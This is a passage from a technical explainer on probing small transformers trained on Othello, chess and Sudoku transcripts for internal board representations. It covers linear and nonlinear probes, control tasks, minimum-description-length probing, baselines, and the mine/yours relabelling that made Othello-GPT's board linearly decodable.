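# Finding abstract concepts inside toy sequence models with probes and activation edits, and what the results say about large models

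## What toy sequence models are, and what it means to find a concept in one

A toy sequence model is a small neural network that researchers train to predict the next item in sequences from a process they understand completely. The process may be a board game, a puzzle or a simulated physical scene, and the items may be moves, words or frames. The network receives only the sequences. Researchers then examine its internal computations to find out whether they encode concepts that never appear explicitly in the sequences, such as the arrangement of pieces on a game board. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that uses neural networks' internal computations to explain what they do. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on transcripts of Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*.

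### How a sequence model computes a prediction

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones on the training data. Researchers then test the network on new data to see whether it has learned a regularity or only memorised its examples. Networks can memorise, as shown by experiments recounted in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), in which networks that generalise well from structured data also fitted random labels perfectly.

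For a sequence model the desired output is the next token. Tokens are the units into which researchers cut a sequence, and they come from a fixed vocabulary: pieces of words in a language model, squares of the board in Othello-GPT. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training lowers the loss

−log p(next token | earlier tokens),

averaged over all positions in all sequences. The loss is zero when the network gives probability 1 to the token that really came next, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Nothing else guides the training. No one supplies a grammar or a rulebook.

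The transformer, the design behind most current language models, makes the prediction in stages. It first looks up a vector for each token. At every position in the sequence this vector then passes through a stack of layers (or blocks). Each block contains an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, and usually a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A mask hides later positions, so that the prediction of move 20 cannot draw on move 21. A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output:

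vector after block k = vector before block k + output of block k.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix turns it into a score for every token, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

The numbers in the residual stream at a given layer and position are activations. They change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. A model with 8 layers that reads 20 moves produces an 8 × 20 grid of activation vectors, and researchers look for a concept in this grid. They usually do this by training a probe, a much smaller model that predicts the concept from the activations, while keeping the original model frozen.

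### From chess transcripts to Othello

Chess was the first board game used in this research. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) observed that a chess transcript determines the exact position on the board, whereas it is hard to say exactly what state of the world ordinary text implies. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games and tested it using only prompts. Their notation gives a move's starting square and then its ending square, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. When the model is given the beginning of a game followed by "f1", its next token is in effect a prediction of where that piece will go. If the piece is a bishop and the model predicts a square that no bishop could reach, this suggests that the model isn't correctly tracking which piece is on f1.

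With the largest training set, the predicted ending square was legal 97.7% of the time, against 74.0% for a model trained on 15,000 games. To test more directly whether the model could locate the pieces, Toshniwal and colleagues inserted a letter for the piece type before a random 15% of the moves during training, so that they could later prompt it with the letter alone. The model output the square of a suitable piece in 100.0% of cases for the type that moved next in the real game, and in 99.6% for other types. The accuracy is high, but these results concern only outputs and leave open whether the network represents the board internally, and in what form.

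Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked inside models of ordinary language. They took BART and T5, two language models already trained on large amounts of general text, and trained them further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. A linear probe on the vectors at a beaker's first mention gave its final contents correctly for about 75% of beakers, compared with about 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. When the researchers took the vectors for a beaker from a text in which it had been emptied and put them into the vectors for another text, most of the continuations were consistent with that beaker being empty. But the probe got every fact about a situation right in at most 53.8% of the adventure-game cases and 14.3% of the beaker cases.

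The Othello-GPT study combined the two approaches by using a world whose state is known exactly and inspecting the model's activations directly. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules and state are much simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. The game ends when no legal moves remain, and the player with more discs wins.

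The game is useful here because discs flip. Suppose Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can now reply on C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal only because D5 has changed colour, but the transcript contains only "C5". To predict legal moves, a network has to make up for that missing information somehow.

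### What Othello-GPT learned to do

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads that run in parallel, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where players never place a disc. The network starts with random parameters, and nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games from human championships. Neither version received a picture of a board, a statement of the rules or a reward for winning.

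Li and colleagues then tested the networks on games held out of training, checking at each step whether the most probable next move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Checking only that a network's top choice is legal is a lenient test, because the network could pass by finding one safe move in each position. The synthetic games allow a stricter test because their moves are random, so the best possible prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and none to the rest. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, retrained a network of this size (about 25 million parameters) and measured a loss of 2.029, where the theoretical minimum is 2.011. A predictor that ignores the game so far scores 4.094. The network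 therefore identifies nearly the full set of legal moves.

The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the same data. After training on the full synthetic set, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. But learning to make legal moves takes a lot of data. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters still made illegal moves 10.4% of the time after training on 2 million games. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% for those without earlier language training, so the single-move figure probably overstates their ability somewhat.

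To test whether the network had simply memorised its games, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. On sequences absent from its training data, the retrained network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Memorised transcripts cannot explain this result, because they would not include those sequences. Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have come up in training. But the network receives only moves, never positions, so memorised transcripts would still not explain the result.

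A network that predicts legal moves accurately may not represent the board. It might combine thousands of local shortcuts, each linking a few recent moves to the likely legality of one square, and still be right nearly always. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the extreme case of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. Hardly anyone would say the table contains a model of the game. The difference matters in practice because shortcuts that work on familiar games may fail on unfamiliar ones, and testing accuracy on familiar games would not reveal this.

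### Decodable, used, editable

To go beyond describing behaviour, researchers make claims about a network's activations. "The network has the concept" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. The disc on D5 after Black opens with C5 can illustrate each meaning.

The colour of D5 is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations in games the probe wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues found this for the whole board, with an error as low as 1.7% per square for a nonlinear probe. Decodability shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

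The network uses the colour if its predictions depend on it. A probe can decode the colour perfectly even when the network doesn't use it. Li and colleagues (2025) explain that one part of the activation vector may hold an exact copy of the board while the later layers read only from another part. Because the vector has 512 dimensions, a probe can easily pick up information that has no effect on the output.

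The colour is editable if researchers can change the activations so that the output fits a different colour. Suppose they edit D5 back to white. White's legal replies on that altered board are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A successful edit should therefore move probability from C6 to B5, D3 and F5, while C4 and E6 remain likely. The network could not have learned this response from a real game, because D5 is always black after this opening.

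A successful edit is good evidence that the network uses the concept, or at least that its output depends on the edited activations. A failed edit is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The network may keep the same information at several layers or positions and so undo a change to one of them, or the probe may supply a poor direction for the edit. When an edit along a probe's direction fails, Brodjian and colleagues therefore conclude only that the probe did not provide a way to control the network, and they try other ways of editing the activations before drawing a conclusion about the network itself.

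### Two meanings of "world model"

When the concepts together make up the full state of the game, researchers call them a world model, a term that has caused much confusion. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, a world model is a component that predicts what will happen next. For example, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) splits an agent into a large network that learns to predict its environment and a small controller that uses those predictions to choose actions.

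Interpretability researchers usually mean something weaker than an explicit simulator when they say "world model". Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. They describe a game as a starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves for any board, and an update rule that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. A world model in this sense requires only that one can recover the current board from the activations. An explicit simulator also contains the update rule in a form that one can run forward, board by board. Othello-GPT could have a world model without containing a simulator, for instance if it worked out each square afresh from the list of moves.

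The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues puts the representational sense into an equation. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into data, f₁ the lower part of the network and φ a simplified description of the world. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, with

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In Othello, α outputs the moves, f₁ maps them to activations, and φ(w) is the board. We restrict g to simple functions because a sufficiently powerful g could compute the board from the moves itself, and the equation would then hold for almost any network.

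Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could read it straight off the input. Whether a square is occupied fails this condition, because a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the transcript or it lies in the centre. The colour of a disc passes, since later moves may have flipped it several times. The world model must also be emergent, meaning that it is not simply contained in the output the network learns to produce. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, so they may contain a mixture of world model and shortcuts, and researchers still dispute how much of each Othello-GPT contains.

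### Why researchers work with toys

Toy models are attractive mainly because researchers can check them against a known right answer. A short program computes the true board after every move, so researchers can label millions of activations for a probe without human judgement and state in advance what each edit should do. They also control the training data. Li and colleagues could withhold a quarter of the game tree, whereas nobody could remove a comparable share of one subject from training data that covers much of the internet and be sure it was gone. Chawla and colleagues point out that separate systems of rules are also difficult to isolate in natural data, so they mixed two Othello-like games in equal amounts.

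Small models also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can test questions about cause by experiment. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same architecture on standard Othello and on three variants with altered rules, with two further training runs for each, and held everything else fixed. If a concept is editable under one set of rules but not another, the rules are the likely reason.

The large language models people care about most lack these advantages. No one can reduce the sources of their training text to a set of rules, and there is no list of the concepts they ought to contain. Li and colleagues hoped that their methods would eventually help with natural language, but it is an open question whether probes and edits that work on a known board also find the concepts a large language model actually uses, and how anyone could tell.

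## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy means

To train a probe on Othello-GPT, researchers first run many games through the frozen network and save the activation vector at each layer after each move. A separate program replays the games and labels each of the 64 squares black, white or empty. The researchers then pair each vector, which has 512 numbers, with the true state of the board after that move. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their pairs to a training set and kept the other 20% for validation.

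The simplest probe is linear. For one square it computes

softmax(Wx),

where x is the activation vector and W is a matrix with one row of 512 weights for each possible value of the square. Multiplying x by a row and adding up the products gives a score for that value. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for D5 are 2 for black, 1 for white and 0 for empty, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If D5 is in fact black, the probe's loss on this example is −log 0.67, or about 0.4. Training adjusts W to lower the average loss. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used this loss at all eight layers of an Othello network, with separate probes for empty squares, the player's own discs and the opponent's.

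A nonlinear probe adds a step in the middle:

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

In a two-layer probe, W₂ turns the activations into intermediate numbers called hidden units. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₁ turns the result into scores. The extra step adds a lot of capacity. A two-layer probe with 128 hidden units has 65,920 weights per square, compared with 1,536 for a linear probe.

Finally, the researchers measure how often the probe is wrong on the held-out pairs, and they repeat the whole procedure at every layer.

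### Choices that change the result

An early layer may not represent the concept yet, and a late one may have partly replaced it with scores for the next move. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the eighth. In the network trained on championship games, the error is lowest after the fourth layer. Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate how well both networks represent the concept.

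The correct label also depends on the token position. The vector at move 20 reflects only the first 20 moves, so its label is the board right after move 20. Li and colleagues also sorted their validation examples by how long a square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate for states that had lasted a while but not too long, a pattern hidden by an average over all positions. They take this to mean that the network is slow to represent some changes and later loses some old ones.

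Researchers also have to decide how large the probe should be and how much data to give it. Li and colleagues got higher accuracy as they added hidden units. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, had 3.5 million games for their linear probes, but training converged after about 100,000 samples. They used the loss on 512 games to decide when to stop training and then tested on 1,000 others, so that the choice of stopping point would not inflate the final score. Simpler concepts need far less data. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes probes fitted to only 1,000 bracket sequences, with at most 128 tokens from each. One is a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts how deeply the brackets are nested.

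How researchers split the data can also inflate the score. The boards after moves 20 and 21 of one game are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the validation set, the probe can partly rely on memory. Li and colleagues split their pairs at random, which allows this. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, had a similar problem in an early version of its experiment, where a random split could put questions about one prompt in both sets. For later probes, the study kept each prompt in a single set. In Othello the leak probably matters little, because Nanda and colleagues tested on whole held-out games and still report 98.7% accuracy for a nonlinear probe with black, white and empty as its labels.

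### What the Othello error rates mean

Li and colleagues probed three networks of the same shape: one with random parameters, one trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games. These are the error rates, in percent, at five of the eight layers.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
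| Linear, championship | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear, synthetic | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear, championship | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonlinear, synthetic | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Random variation in fitting the probes does not explain the gaps, since no standard deviation exceeded 0.10 percentage points over 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

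An accuracy of 79.6%, which is what the best linear probe achieves, sounds respectable. But 52.95% of the squares in the data are empty, so a guesser that always answered "empty" would be wrong only about 47% of the time. A skill score takes this into account:

skill = 1 − (probe's error ÷ error of the trivial guess).

A probe that does no better than the trivial guess has a skill of 0, and a perfect probe has a skill of 1. The best linear probe scores 1 − 20.4/47, or about 0.57, and the best nonlinear probe about 0.96. The nonlinear probe on the random network at layer 7 scores 0.44, although that network has learned nothing about Othello.

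The random network scores well above zero because even random layers preserve some information about which moves were played, and the list of moves shows which squares are occupied. Consider a guesser that knows exactly which squares are occupied and tosses a coin for the colour. It is wrong on half of the occupied squares, which is about 23.5% of all squares, and its skill is 0.5. The linear probes on the championship network never get below 23.6%. Their errors are about what one would expect if they had found the occupied squares and almost nothing about colour, and colour is the part of the board that makes Othello interesting. The linear probe on the synthetic network does only slightly better. (The choice of labels is partly to blame, since a linear probe does far better with "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white.)

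"Always empty" is also a weak baseline. Nanda and colleagues guessed the most common state of each square at each point in the game, without looking at any activations, and were right 61.8% of the time. Measured against this guess's 38.2% error, the best linear probe's skill drops to 0.47 and the random network's to 0.31, while the best nonlinear probe stays at 0.96. Researchers should therefore report which trivial guess they used, and preferably use the best one available.

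Baselines can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, while Li and colleagues report 71% to 73% for the corresponding probes. The lower figures are below the accuracy of always guessing "empty". A well-fitted probe should come close to that accuracy whatever the network contains, so the low figures more likely reflect a poorly fitted probe than a lack of information in the network. A weak baseline makes the trained network look better by comparison, so researchers should fit the baseline probe as carefully as the main one.

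### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe could itself compute the board from the moves, so a low error alone doesn't show that the network computed it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. The paper argues that a probe's results depend on what the probe can learn as well as on the representation.

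In Othello, the random network helps guard against this error to some extent. If the two-layer probe could compute colours from a jumble of moves, it should do much better than the linear probe on the random network, but its lowest error there is 25.4%, against 26.7% for the linear probe. This suggests that the trained network does most of the computation behind the two-layer probe's 1.7% error. The comparison isn't conclusive, because training may also arrange the moves so that the probe needs only a little computation to get the colours.

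Hewitt and Liang devised a more direct test, which they call a control task. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, and trained probes to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they drew a random part of speech for every distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "market" happened to draw "adverb", every "market" counted as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The score is

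selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached much of that accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a common way to restrain a model by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, hardly helped.

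The larger probe's extra capacity can lead to mistakes that the linear probe makes much less often. For example, the larger probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, that the word is a name and that it ends in -s, into a label that ELMo itself may not represent.

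Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). When the network above ELMo's word vectors was left untrained, the probe's accuracy was 96.3%, only slightly below the second layer's, and its selectivity was 20.6. Hewitt and Liang's explanation for the second layer's higher selectivity is that individual words are harder to identify there, so a probe has to rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

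### Control tasks outside language

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to other properties. Othello illustrates the difficulty, because no token has a fixed colour that a probe could memorise.

For three small sequence tasks, *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that shuffles whole sequences of labels, so that one sequence's activations are paired with another's correct states. The real probes were nearly perfect on two tasks and at least 93.8% accurate on the third. The control probes did no better than guessing from position alone, which was right 24% of the time on bracket depth. In Othello, this would mean training a probe on one game's activations and another game's boards. Such a probe could learn little more than how the board usually looks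 after a given number of moves, so its accuracy should be near the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues found for guessing each square's most common state.

This control differs from Hewitt and Liang's original, in which the words appear again in the held-out sentences, so memorising them improves the score. Memorising a shuffled sequence doesn't help the probe on a new one. The shuffled control shows how much a probe gains from position alone, but it may not detect a probe powerful enough to compute the concept from the moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy and describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs, although how the labels are assigned makes a considerable difference.

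*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a deeper objection. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random labels don't guarantee that only the probe can solve the control task, because the model's representation may contain what the task requires, such as the identity of each word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy comes from the probe rather than the representation.

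### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Control tasks leave researchers adjusting the probe until the gap looks right. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a different measure, which also counts what it costs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same probe, the message needs

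L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

where yᵢ is the true label of example i and xᵢ its activation vector. For 1,000 Othello squares and no useful probe, each label costs log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which comes to 1,585 bits in total. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the cost falls to 152 bits.

But Bob doesn't have the probe, and a large probe that has memorised thousands of labels takes many bits to describe. Voita and Titov charge for it in two ways. The variational code treats the probe's weights θ as uncertain and adds the cost of describing them:

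L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution Alice learns by training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far β is from α. Weights that need only rough values take fewer bits to send.

The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

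L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where θᵢ are the weights learned from the first i blocks. Voita and Titov let the data grow from 0.1% of the set to all of it, roughly doubling at each step. A probe that learns quickly from few examples saves bits on every later block, so a concept that the network encodes in a simple form gets a short code.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tests a large probe with two hidden layers on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and on their control task, which gives each word a random tag. Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. The probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, although the variational code needed only 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones. On the next layer, the code needed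 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On that same layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

Description length is also steadier than accuracy. On the lowest layer, accuracy ranked the wrong task higher in 8 of 10 probe settings, while code length ranked the tasks correctly in all 10. Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on a layer of the trained ELMo and 95.7% when random matrices replaced everything above the word vectors, but the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For toy models, the online code is probably the more convenient choice because it only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly on larger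 and larger subsets of the data.

### What the input already contains

Even a selective and economical probe may be reading something that the network didn't have to learn. The usual test is to run the same probe on the same architecture with random parameters. In *Inside the Loop*, where the network follows links among 16 nodes, probes on an untrained model stay within 0.008 of chance, so the signal in the trained model must come from training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports the opposite for a network that builds molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every chemical property, and for drug-likeness they scored 0.581 against 0.586. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had changed something that these probes couldn't detect.

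Another baseline trains the probe directly on the raw input, with no network. Brodjian and colleagues compared probes on trained networks with probes on random networks and on the raw history of observations. They found that in some game variants, probes could read the board just as well without a trained network.

The raw input may contain shortcuts that researchers overlook. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) studies language models that carry out customer-service tasks by calling software tools. The probe predicts whether one call depends on another. Its score is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Using only five numbers about where the two calls occur, without a language model, gave a score of 0.792. The tasks follow a fixed routine of finding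 the customer, fetching the order and changing or cancelling it, so the order of the calls reveals most of the answer. Activations from a 32-billion-parameter model with random weights scored 0.755 on their own and 0.738 when combined with the position numbers, which is lower than the score for the position numbers alone.

Even so, the probe on the random-weight model beat versions trained on shuffled labels by 0.159, a margin far too large to be chance. Shuffling breaks every link between input and label, including shortcuts such as position, so beating this control shows only that some link exists. To measure what the activations add, the same study uses conditional probing. It trains one probe on the simple features and another on those features plus the activations, and reports the difference.

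A probe can also score well by reading a correlated concept from the activations. In Othello, the player who placed a disc is a good predictor of its present colour, and a probe that detected only who placed it would be right about every disc that has never flipped. Its average accuracy over all squares would look fairly good, but it would fail on discs that have flipped an odd number of times, so those are the squares on which to test it. A control can also hold the correlated feature fixed. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying the step. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the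 same step. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

A network may also encode a concept it has no use for. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

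### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available, because they saw probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a concept, and a weak probe gives too low an estimate. A network might also store a concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this in their own data. Their nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones at predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, even after they adjusted the probes for selectivity. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes with black and white as labels, they might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no internal representation of the board.

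One reason to use a simple probe is that it has less capacity to memorise or compute. A linear probe also tests for information in a form the network can readily use, since every layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by matrices. Nanda and colleagues add that a linear probe is easier to interpret, because it identifies a concept with a direction in the activations.

For toy models, the argument from information gives no reason to prefer activations to the input. The transcript already contains all the information about the board, and no layer can add to it, so an unlimited probe would do as well on the raw moves as on any activation. Othello-GPT's middle layers stand out because the board is easy to extract from them, and measuring that ease requires limiting the probe or penalizing its size. But this doesn't justify using only linear probes. Belinkov reports a later proposal by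 Pimentel and colleagues to plot accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, which seems the best answer to the dispute. The concept is easy to read if even the smallest probes are accurate, but if accuracy rises only when the probe becomes large, the probe may be computing the concept itself. Li and colleagues' comparison of different numbers of hidden units is an example of such a plot.

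### A checklist for probe results

Belinkov advises researchers to define the probing task clearly, set upper and lower bounds, and choose controls that fit the question, though he doesn't ask every study to run every control. In a toy model the upper bound is easy to set, because the program that supplies the labels is always right. The table below lists what a report on a toy model should contain. Even if a probe passes every check, it shows only that the concept can be decoded.

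| What to report | How the failure shows |
|---|---|
| The share of each label and the best trivial guess | Accuracy is high but skill is close to zero |
| How the data was split | Accuracy drops when whole games are held out |
| Results for every layer, with the token position and amount of data | The finding holds only at one hand-picked layer |
| The spread over random seeds | The ranking of layers changes from one seed to the next |
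| The same probe, fitted with equal care, on an untrained network | The untrained network scores almost as well, or the baseline falls below a constant guess |
| A probe on the raw input or on position alone | Adding the activations brings little or no gain |
| A control task suited to the data | Control accuracy is nearly as high as real accuracy |
| Accuracy at several probe sizes, or description length | High accuracy requires a large probe or a great deal of data |
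| Errors on cases where the concept and its correlates disagree | The probe is right about unflipped discs and wrong about flipped ones |

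## Choosing the concept to probe for

A probe learns to predict only the labels that researchers give it. If they choose the wrong labels, even a carefully checked probe can fail on a network that represents a concept very close to the one they intended, as linear probes did on Othello-GPT.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, as most people would. Nanda and colleagues probed the same network with the labels mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Their linear probes never exceeded 75.0% accuracy with the old labels, which is about what one gets by knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colours. Switching to the new labels raised accuracy to 90.9% at the earliest layer and 99.6% at the best one, higher than the 98.7% that the best nonlinear probe achieved with the old labels.

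The D5 example shows why the labels matter so much. Black opens with C5 and turns D5 black. White moves next, so D5 is now "yours". If White replies on C4, D5 stays black, but it is Black's turn again, so D5 becomes "mine". To get the colour from "mine" and "yours", a probe must also account for whose turn it is.

| Player to move | The disc is | Its colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
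| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

The disc is white when exactly one of two statements is true: "White is to move" and "the disc is yours". Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or, and no linear probe can compute it. Let m be 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe scores the colour as

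am + bt + c,

and it should give a positive number for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. If the four cases are equally common, the weights that minimise the probe's loss are all zero, which amounts to guessing.

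A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units per square. The sum

ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

is 1 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues had learned to do something like this. It would then have been computing the colour from two simpler concepts in the activations.

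Nanda found the better labels by studying individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the reverse on even-numbered moves. He then trained one linear probe for black and white on odd moves and another on even moves. Each was nearly perfect, because the same player is always to move within each set. The two probes' directions were almost exact opposites, and each probe worked fairly well on the other's moves once he flipped its output. A probe trained on all moves has to find one direction that fits both sets, and the two opposite directions largely cancel.

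In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and if every disc changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's. If the network represents the board from the current player's point of view, it can use the same computation for both. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. Editing activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions also changes the predicted moves, so the evidence for these labels goes beyond probe accuracy.

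Othello-GPT also represents concepts beyond the current state of the board, such as which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify these discs. Since few discs flip on any one move, they measured the probe's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The probe scored 97.1 out of 100 at the best layer. They had not expected this, because a transformer doesn't update a board one move at a time and so has no obvious use for a list of changes.

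### Rows, columns and boxes

In Othello, the researchers probed the right unit, the individual square, but used the wrong labels. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) describe a case where the unit was wrong as well. They trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and the solver must fill them so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The transformer filled every cell correctly in 97.5% of held-out puzzles.

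Kniazev and Fijalkow probed the activations at the token that marks the end of the clues, before the network had placed any digits of its own. They first trained 81 linear probes to predict the digit in each cell, and accuracy levelled off at about 80%. Guessing among nine digits would be right about 11% of the time. The activations therefore contain a lot of information about the cells, but a linear probe can't extract all of it.

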